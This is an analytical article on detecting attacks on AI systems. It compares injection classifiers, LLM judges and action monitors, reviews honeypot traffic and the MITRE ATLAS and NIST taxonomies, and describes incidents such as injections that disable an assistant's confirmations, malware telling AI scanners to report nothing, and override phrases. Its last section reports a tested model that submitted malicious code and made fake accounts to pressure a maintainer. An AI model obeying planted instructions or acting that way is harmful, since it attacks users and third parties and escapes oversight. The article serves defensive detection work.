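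Fixed rules do better when the thing they look for can't be reworded. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that has more than 1,400 rules for known vulnerabilities in over 75 AI software components. A rule can check whether a server's version number falls in the vulnerable range, which doesn't depend on wording. The scanner uses a language model for findings that depend on what code or text means.

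### What classifiers learn

The usual alternative to text patterns is a classifier, a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each input, and the monitor raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, a classifier caught 96% of the attacks, while the 75 patterns caught 14%.

Other tests produced much more mixed results. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 classifiers on the text that tools return to an agent, such as calendar entries and bank records, in two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu also used BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. For each classifier and data set, Liu chose the threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows the share of attacks that five of the classifiers caught at these thresholds.

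| Classifier | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Wolf Defender | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. This is because its training data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The test attacks weren't among them, but the emails and tables around the attacks looked much like those in the training examples.

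Liu also tested whether a classifier is better at catching attacks that were in its training data. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. It caught 52% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 instructions and 56% of those containing one of the other nine, so training on the instruction didn't help. Horizon-Labs was trained on none of the 62, but its training data included other instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, and it came first on both sets of agent tasks.

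What counts as a "new attack" therefore depends on the detection method. A text pattern fails when the wording is new. A classifier can often handle new wording but may fail when the surrounding text is of a new kind, and a company can cause that failure by connecting its agent to a new tool. Whether a classifier catches an attack also depends on the attack's goal. No classifier except PIGuard caught more than 39% of the BIPIA instructions that asked the model to do an unrelated, harmless task.

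False alarm rates vary just as widely. At its normal threshold, PIGuard would have stopped 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks, while Horizon-Labs would have stopped none. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score for an attack. In the contract study, four of 11 classifiers flagged between 43% and 100% of untouched contracts. Shire and Kim trained three classifiers that did very well on ordinary test data, but found no threshold at which any of them kept that performance while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless prompts about security.

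One reason is that most classifiers don't take the user's request as input. An instruction in a manual to delete a file may be what the user wanted to find. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a small language model trained to classify a retrieved document together with the user's question. It caught 99.4% of attacks and flagged 2.6% of harmless documents. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, which receives only the document, caught 90% of attacks but flagged 69% of harmless documents.

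A large general-purpose model can do the same job without special training. Heimann and colleagues, who work for a contract-review software company, had Claude Haiku 4.5 screen each section of a contract and sent the sections it flagged to the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Together, the models caught 90% of the planted instructions and flagged none of 683 untouched contracts. These are the best results so far for a realistic type of document, though zero in 683 is compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, or 4,000 false alerts per million contracts.

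How well such a judge works depends heavily on its prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four prompts for the same judge, and the results ranged from catching 11% of indirect injections with a false-positive rate of 1.4% to catching 93% with a false-positive rate of 18.9%. The prompt is in effect another detection rule, and a team has to test it like one. A judge also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to inject instructions into the judge, which isn't possible with a text pattern. Yang and colleagues had to protect their own scanner against this kind of attack.

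### Rules on what the agent does

The last approach, like a list of permitted actions, checks the tool call rather than the wording. It compares the call with the user's request. In Crone's example, the user asks for a summary of prices, and the tool call is an unrelated search for passwords.

*HARDE* (2026) describes a case in which a file contained an instruction for an agent to invite an outsider to collaborate on a software project. Sending an invitation isn't malicious in itself, so a fixed list of forbidden actions might well allow it. A monitor that could see the whole session traced the invitation to the file rather than the user's request and blocked it. The agent then finished its original task.

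Measured detection rates for this approach are scarce. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, tried three defenses on an agent built on the model GPT-5.6 Terra. Without any defense, one of 43 attacks succeeded. The defenses did as follows:

- A second model compared each tool call with the user's request. It blocked 6% of legitimate calls, and one attack still succeeded.
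- Fixed checks on the details of each call, including a list of allowed addresses, also let one attack through.
- Giving the agent only the tools that the request called for stopped all 43 attacks.

One success in 43 is far too few to rank the defenses, as Shaw acknowledges. The 6% figure is more informative because it comes from several hundred calls, and it is much too high for a rule that alerts an analyst every time it matches. With a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, restricting the tools also raised the number of harmless tasks that failed from one in 12 to two in 12.

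Shaw also compared two ways of counting successful attacks across 258 recorded runs. Counting an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, as some tests do, gave a success rate of 21.7%. Also checking what the agent had done with the tool lowered the rate to 1.2%. A detection rule that matched only the tool's name would have fired on 56 runs and been correct on three of them. For the PDF, a rule that fires on every file search would be useless, but one that also checks the search terms might work.

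All these figures come from fixed sets of attacks, and defenses that do well on such sets routinely fail against attackers who know the defense and adapt to it, as Shaw notes.

Expel's detection requires suspicious text and an unrelated tool call in the same session, which should remove many false alarms. As a rough example, suppose there are a million sessions with one tool call each, and 100 are attacks. If a classifier has a false-positive rate of 1%, a judge wrongly flags 6% of calls, and their mistakes are independent, both would flag about 600 harmless sessions. If the classifier caught 82% of the attacks and the judge flagged all of those too, 82 of about 682 alerts would be real, or about one in eight. The real share would probably be lower, because a harmless session that sets off one check may be more likely to set off the other.

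## How well the taxonomies match observed attacks

The detection rates for prompt injection come mostly from test attacks written by researchers. Real attackers may behave differently, and a taxonomy can fail to match them in three ways. Attackers may do things that fit no class, so nobody thinks to write a rule for them. Some classes may describe attacks that nobody has tried outside a laboratory, so their rules never fire. Or the classes may all be sound, but the number of entries may not reflect how common each attack is, with eight for a rare attack and one for an attack that happens every day.

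### A decoy model server

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) used a honeypot, a decoy server with no legitimate users, to find out what attackers do. It imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. By default, Ollama accepts commands without a password from anyone who can reach it. Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, lists nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers, so the decoy was realistic.

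Elzer and colleagues ran four copies for 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026, two in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network. Together, the copies logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. About 79% were only requests for the server's model list or software version. Another 19% were prompts, usually a trivial sum or a request to repeat a word, presumably sent to check that the model worked. Only 1.4% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete a model, but these included most of the serious attacks on the server itself.

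The table shows the main kinds of attack, the ATLAS tactics that Elzer and colleagues assigned to them, and the closest class in NIST's index.

| Attack | What the decoy received | ATLAS tactics | Closest NIST class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 55 download requests with file paths, some leading to cloud credentials or login keys, and 10 with internal web addresses | Execution, Credential Access, Discovery, Collection | None |
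| Cryptomining | Model configuration files with code to run mining software | Execution, Persistence, Command and Control | None |
| Model spoofing | 29 attempts to create a model under the name of an official one | AI Attack Staging, Persistence, Defense Evasion | Supply chain heading (.05), loosely |
| Resource exhaustion | Floods of input, requests for endless output | Impact | Energy-latency (.014) |
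| Direct prompt injection | Instructions to ignore earlier ones or reveal secrets | Credential Access, Discovery, Collection | .018 |

The first two rows have no NIST class because the attacker wants the computer rather than the model. A team that took all its rules from NIST's index would miss these attacks, although ordinary security controls arguably already deal with them.

Across all the traffic, Elzer and colleagues found behavior that they placed under 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics. The exceptions were Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, which the decoy's design left little room for. The 14 include reconnaissance, resource development and attack staging, the three tactics that the monitoring company Expel leaves empty because it considers them invisible to defenders. (The study calls the staging tactic AI Attack Adaptation, so its name has apparently changed again.)

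Matching 14 of the 16 tactics is weaker evidence of a good fit than it sounds, because the tactics are so broad that almost anything an intruder does belongs under one of them. Connecting to a server that has no password counts as both Initial Access and AI Model Access, and Exfiltration is included because of probes that could have led to data theft. Elzer and colleagues also did the mapping themselves, and another team might have matched the traffic to fewer tactics. Mapping the same traffic to individual techniques would be a harder test.

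It is also unclear how much of the traffic came from attackers. In one campaign, the sender tried to create a model with an instruction to send user data to attacker.example.com. The domain example.com is reserved for documentation, so nobody could have collected the data there, and the sender was probably checking whether the server had the flaw. Most of the 31 requests with outside web addresses used callback addresses from a security testing tool, and both criminals and researchers use such tools to find targets.

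The decoy could attract only some kinds of attack. It used prepared answers and simple rules instead of a real model, so anyone who needed a working model would soon have left. It did no training, which ruled out poisoning. Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, but the decoy had no agent reading email or web pages, so attackers had no obvious way to attempt it.

How common an activity appears also depends on whether one counts requests or the addresses that sent them. The decoys received similar numbers of requests to download a model (3,832) and visits to the server's front page (3,429), but the downloads came from 45 addresses and the visits from 1,072. One address sent more than 63,000 requests to a single decoy. A team that set its priorities by the number of log entries would mostly be responding to a few persistent machines.

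### What MITRE's case studies contain

The ATLAS case studies cover a much wider range of attacks. MITRE's July 2026 data contain 68 case studies, with 18 classed as incidents and 50 as exercises. MITRE assigns maturity levels only to techniques. In one incident, the intruders were researchers who found that anyone could register for a private code repository belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The other 17 incidents, a quarter of all the case studies, involved real attackers.

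| Main method | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving an identity check or a phishing detector | 4 | Wigs, animated photos, altered logos |
| Malicious code or prompts in a package, tool or model file | 4 | Malware in models on Hugging Face, a public model repository |
| Stolen credentials or an unprotected server | 3 | Resale of access to other people's AI accounts |
| Poisoned training data | 2 | Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to be abusive |
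| An AI service as part of the attacker's own malware | 2 | Malware that asks a language model for its next commands |
| Copying a model through its answers | 1 | Campaigns against Anthropic's Claude |
| Prompt injection in content that a model reads | 1 | Malware with a message for AI scanners |

About half of the 17 cases fit one of NIST's classes, at least loosely. The rest relied on stolen access, ordinary malware or AI as a tool. ATLAS covers all 17, but this match is partly circular because MITRE develops ATLAS's techniques alongside the cases it collects.

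Some classes are almost absent from the incidents. None of the 17 involves a backdoor in the sense of a learned behavior activated by a trigger. ATLAS does include exercises on such backdoors, including one in which researchers found 54 Android apps whose models were vulnerable to them.

The difference is greatest for indirect prompt injection, which features in about 20 of the exercises and only one of the incidents. That incident is Skynet, a malware prototype found in June 2025, which contained text instructing any AI scanner to report no malware. The security company Check Point tried the text on several models, and it didn't work. In another case, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data even if the user never opened the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and MITRE records no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

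A maturity level leaves out much of this detail, because a technique counts as Realized after one real use. Also, not every step listed for an incident is known to have happened. MITRE lists Erode AI Model Integrity as a step in the Clearview case, but reports only that future releases could have been compromised. A team that sets its priorities by maturity should also read the underlying cases.

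MITRE's new case studies are still mostly exercises, which make up ten of the 11 added in June and July 2026. The other is a December 2024 incident in which a group used stolen credentials to get around the restrictions on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

### Three recent incidents in both schemes

Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how the classes apply to real cases. The ATLAS column lists the tactics whose definitions best fit each incident, which may differ from MITRE's own mapping.

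| Incident | Closest NIST class | ATLAS tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive prompt in Amazon's coding assistant, July 2025 | Supply chain heading (.05), but no class that fits | Initial Access, Execution, Impact |
| Email theft through a fake Postmark tool, September 2025 | None, though the harm is to privacy | Resource Development, Initial Access, Exfiltration |
| Copying of Claude's abilities, reported in February 2026 | Model extraction (.031) | AI Model Access, Exfiltration |

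In the first incident, someone used a GitHub access token with excessive permissions to add code to an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. Amazon released the altered version four days later. The code was meant to start an agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped it from running. The attack fits neither of NIST's injection classes. In direct injection the attacker is the assistant's user, and in indirect injection the attacker plants the prompt in a document the assistant reads. This attacker put the prompt in the extension's code. Checking the release's signature wouldn't have protected customers, because the release came from Amazon.

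In the Postmark case, an impostor published a working software package that let AI agents send email through Postmark, a delivery service. The impostor waited until the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week, then released an update that copied every email to the impostor's own address. The agent still called the tool with the right recipient, but the tool added another. A rule that compares the agent's tool calls with a list of permitted recipients would therefore have flagged nothing. The same rule on the outgoing mail server would have caught the first copied email, so where a team applies the rule matters more here than which taxonomy class the team assigns it to.

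The third case fits both schemes easily but is still hard to detect. According to Anthropic, three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 accounts to send Claude 16 million queries, an average of about 670 per account, and then trained their own models on the answers. The obvious rule for detecting model extraction is to flag any account that sends unusually many queries, but that could have missed nearly all of these accounts. A rule would have to link the accounts, for example through shared payment details or similar prompts, and classifying the attack as model extraction does not show that this is needed.

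### Do real attackers use simple methods?

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) argued that research on attacks had lost touch with practice. Much academic work on evasion depends on computing a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel, or other input value, to increase the model's error as fast as possible. The paper argued that real attackers use easier methods.

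One of the ATLAS incidents comes from this paper. The logs of a commercial phishing detector contained fake login pages whose makers had altered company logos by hand. The changes got the pages past the model that compares logos, but other parts of the system flagged them.

Most of the newer evidence supports the argument, and none of the 17 incident summaries mentions gradients. One man in MITRE's collection passed an identity check by wearing the same wig in his selfie as in the photo on his forged driver's license, and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. The model was arguably right that the two faces matched. Two other people got past a Chinese tax office's face recognition with software that animates still photos, and collected $77 million. The attacks on the Ollama decoys used published flaws and plain requests.

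The copying of Claude is an exception, because training a model on another model's answers takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Deepfake tools are a partial exception. Criminals can buy one called ProKYC, which generates fake identity documents and matching selfie videos. Its makers have already done the difficult part, so buyers need no mathematics. It might be more accurate to argue that attackers seldom develop advanced methods themselves but will use them once somebody sells them.

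AI agents could make this more common. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on recent attacks carried out by agents. The agents used common tools and exploited no new weaknesses, but they were much faster and more persistent, at low cost. The Centre was describing attacks made with AI, not attacks on AI models. Still, the sceptical argument depends on cost, and an agent that can cheaply run known exploits against a thousand servers could presumably also run published evasion code. The expensive methods would then lose their main disadvantage.

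If unknown incidents resemble the known ones, there is currently more reason to prioritize detection rules for stolen credentials, exposed servers and tampered packages than rules for mathematically optimized inputs.

### Attacks that nobody reports

They may not. An attack enters the record only if someone notices it and then publishes it, so

expected reports = attacks × chance of detection × chance of publication.

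Suppose attackers carry out 100 credential thefts and 100 backdoor attacks. Victims detect half of the thefts and 2% of the backdoors, and publish half of what they detect. The public record would then contain 25 thefts and one backdoor, so thefts would appear 25 times as common even though the two are equally common. These rates are invented, but a well-made backdoor is harder to notice than a large bill for someone else's use of an AI account.

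Even noisy attacks can go undetected for a long time. Attackers exploited Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many machines, for at least seven months before the security company Oligo discovered the attacks. The intruders behind SesameOp, malware that received commands through an OpenAI service, had been on the victim's system for several months before they were detected.

Some groups are also more likely to publish attacks than others. Security companies reported at least eight of the 17 incidents, and technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic reported most of the rest. No bank, hospital or shop reported an attack on its own AI system. Researchers have a strong incentive to publish successful exercises, which probably explains part of the 50 to 18 split.

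The absence of backdoors from the incidents is weak evidence that nobody plants them. The shortage of indirect prompt injections is somewhat stronger evidence that attackers rarely use them, since stolen data and deleted files tend to attract attention. It would be stronger still if companies kept the content logs that an investigator needs to recognize an injection. Without them, a leaked customer list may be recorded as ordinary data theft. There is also newer evidence that attackers have started to use injection. Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE describes as mainly an update on recent adversary activity, includes techniques for prompt injection and for stealing data through AI agents (三村, 2026, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*).

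A team shouldn't weight its detection rules by the number of case studies alone, because MITRE chose the cases to illustrate techniques, and each counts once whether it involved one person or 24,000 accounts. A better weighting would combine how often an attack is seen, how likely it is to go unseen, and how much damage it would do to the team's company.

### OpenClaw and the missing techniques

OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that runs on the user's own devices and can act without constant supervision, provided the clearest recent test of whether ATLAS can accommodate new attacks. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, February 2026) announced that MITRE had mapped a series of OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS. As the title indicates, some of the techniques the investigators found were new to the catalog, even though MITRE had added a large group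 of techniques for agents only a few months earlier.

MITRE published four case studies:

- *Exposed control panels.* A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Some gave access to passwords and keys for other services, and on at least one the researcher gained full control of the container (a sealed-off environment) in which the assistant ran.
- *A poisoned skill.* The same researcher published an add-on containing a prompt injection. Within eight hours, 16 users had downloaded and run it.
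- *A malicious link.* One click let an attacker steal the assistant's login token, turn off its requests for confirmation and run commands on the user's computer.
- *A malicious web page.* An injection on the page added lasting instructions to the assistant's future system prompts, so that the attacker could keep sending it orders.

Sundar reports that the team looked for chokepoints, techniques that attackers depend on however they get in. This idea is useful for a monitor because the four attacks begin differently but all end with commands running on the victim's system. A rule on those commands might catch all four, while a rule on web pages could catch only the last. OpenClaw's users also want it to run commands, so the rule would need a baseline of the usual ones.

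Sundar calls these cases incidents, but MITRE classifies all four as exercises in its data. The chokepoints are therefore steps that researchers depended on, and real attackers may prefer other steps.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, looked for gaps in a different way. They collected 93 threats, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 55 from research papers and 12 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. One of their aims was to find threats that ATLAS lacked. They name three in particular:

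- *Stealing models through commercial APIs.* ATLAS already had a technique for extraction through an API in April 2025, and MITRE added the Claude case in March 2026. NIST has .031.
- *Leaks of training data that a model has memorized.* This falls under NIST's privacy heading.
- *Preference-guided attacks.* The attacker repeatedly has the model compare options and uses its choices to improve a jailbreak. This is a new method, but its result is still a jailbreak, which both schemes cover.

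None of the three now needs a new top-level class. Whether the third counts as a gap depends on how narrow the classes should be. A separate entry for it might be worthwhile for detection, since a long series of comparison questions would look different in a log from a single role-play prompt.

The study's figures call for some caution. Foundjem and colleagues describe the 26 ATLAS threats as real-world incidents, but ATLAS has only 18 incidents even now, so some of the 26 were probably exercises. They also used a language model to extract attack techniques from the papers, and they list GPT-2 as a convolutional neural network, though it is a language model with a quite different design.

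### Can monthly releases keep up?

MITRE has responded to complaints about gaps by publishing faster, and has moved to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter also report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 new case studies, an easier way for outsiders to submit material, and a first rapid response report on an emerging incident. We can use the dates in the MITRE data to check how quickly attacks on agents have been added to the catalog as case studies.

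| Attack | Date of the attack | Added to ATLAS | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection that spreads between email assistants | March 2024 | March 2025 | 12 months |
| False facts planted in an assistant's memory | February 2024 | November 2025 | 21 months |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's description | April 2025 | March 2026 | 12 months |
| Fake Postmark tool | September 2025 | March 2026 | About 6 months |
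| Poisoned OpenClaw skill | January 2026 | February 2026 | 11 days |
| Injection that exposes secrets in a coding workflow | June 2026 | July 2026 | 8 weeks |

All six are now in the catalog, and the delays have become much shorter, so the reply has merit. MITRE may also have added some of the techniques before the matching cases. But it was still adding older attacks in July 2026, when it added one from August 2025 that controls Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations. A release schedule only limits how long an entry waits after somebody has written it.

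NIST has been slower, and its separate index of attacks on agents is still a draft. The slow pace helps auditors, who need the numbers they cite to stay the same, but it makes the index a poor source of rules for new products.

Despite the new entries, several ATLAS tactics in the July data still have definitions that suit attacks on models better than attacks on agents. The definition of Exfiltration begins with the theft of AI artifacts or information about the AI system, whereas the Postmark attacker wanted other people's email. Defense Evasion means hiding from security software that uses AI, although Elzer and colleagues also use it for foreign-language prompts meant to get past a model's content filters. Execution refers to malicious code, but an agent that obeys an injected instruction to forward a file may run only its normal, harmless code.

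Analysts can easily apply these definitions to attacks they don't strictly cover, but two analysts may do so differently, and then their counts of attacks per tactic won't be comparable. Adding one sentence to each definition would help more than adding ten more techniques.

### An attack with no outside attacker

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its safeguards against cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent.

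NIST's taxonomy has no obvious place for this case. An integrity violation requires an adversary who interferes with the system, and nobody had done so. Misuse doesn't fit either, because the testers had removed the safeguards on purpose, so no attacker had to get around them. The November draft of NIST's next edition, by Maia Hamin, covers agents but still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

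ATLAS has a similar difficulty. All 16 of its tactic definitions begin with "The adversary is". One solution is to treat the model as the adversary. Creating fake accounts would then be resource development, and submitting the code would be an attempt at initial access. This works well for the software project, which faced a fairly ordinary supply chain attack and could use ATT&CK to describe it. It is less helpful to the organization running the model, because its own system was the source of the attack and nobody had broken in.

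A monitor that checks actions against a permitted list can flag a model for opening accounts or sending code to a stranger's project without identifying the cause, provided the list excludes those actions. The cause matters once someone has to respond. If the model acted without interference, there is no injected document to remove or intruder to lock out, and reloading the signed weights restores the same model. The team then has to restrict what the model can do, retrain it or stop using it.

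The episode doesn't fit ATLAS's two types of case study either. It began as an exercise, but it involved a real project whose maintainer had not agreed to take part.
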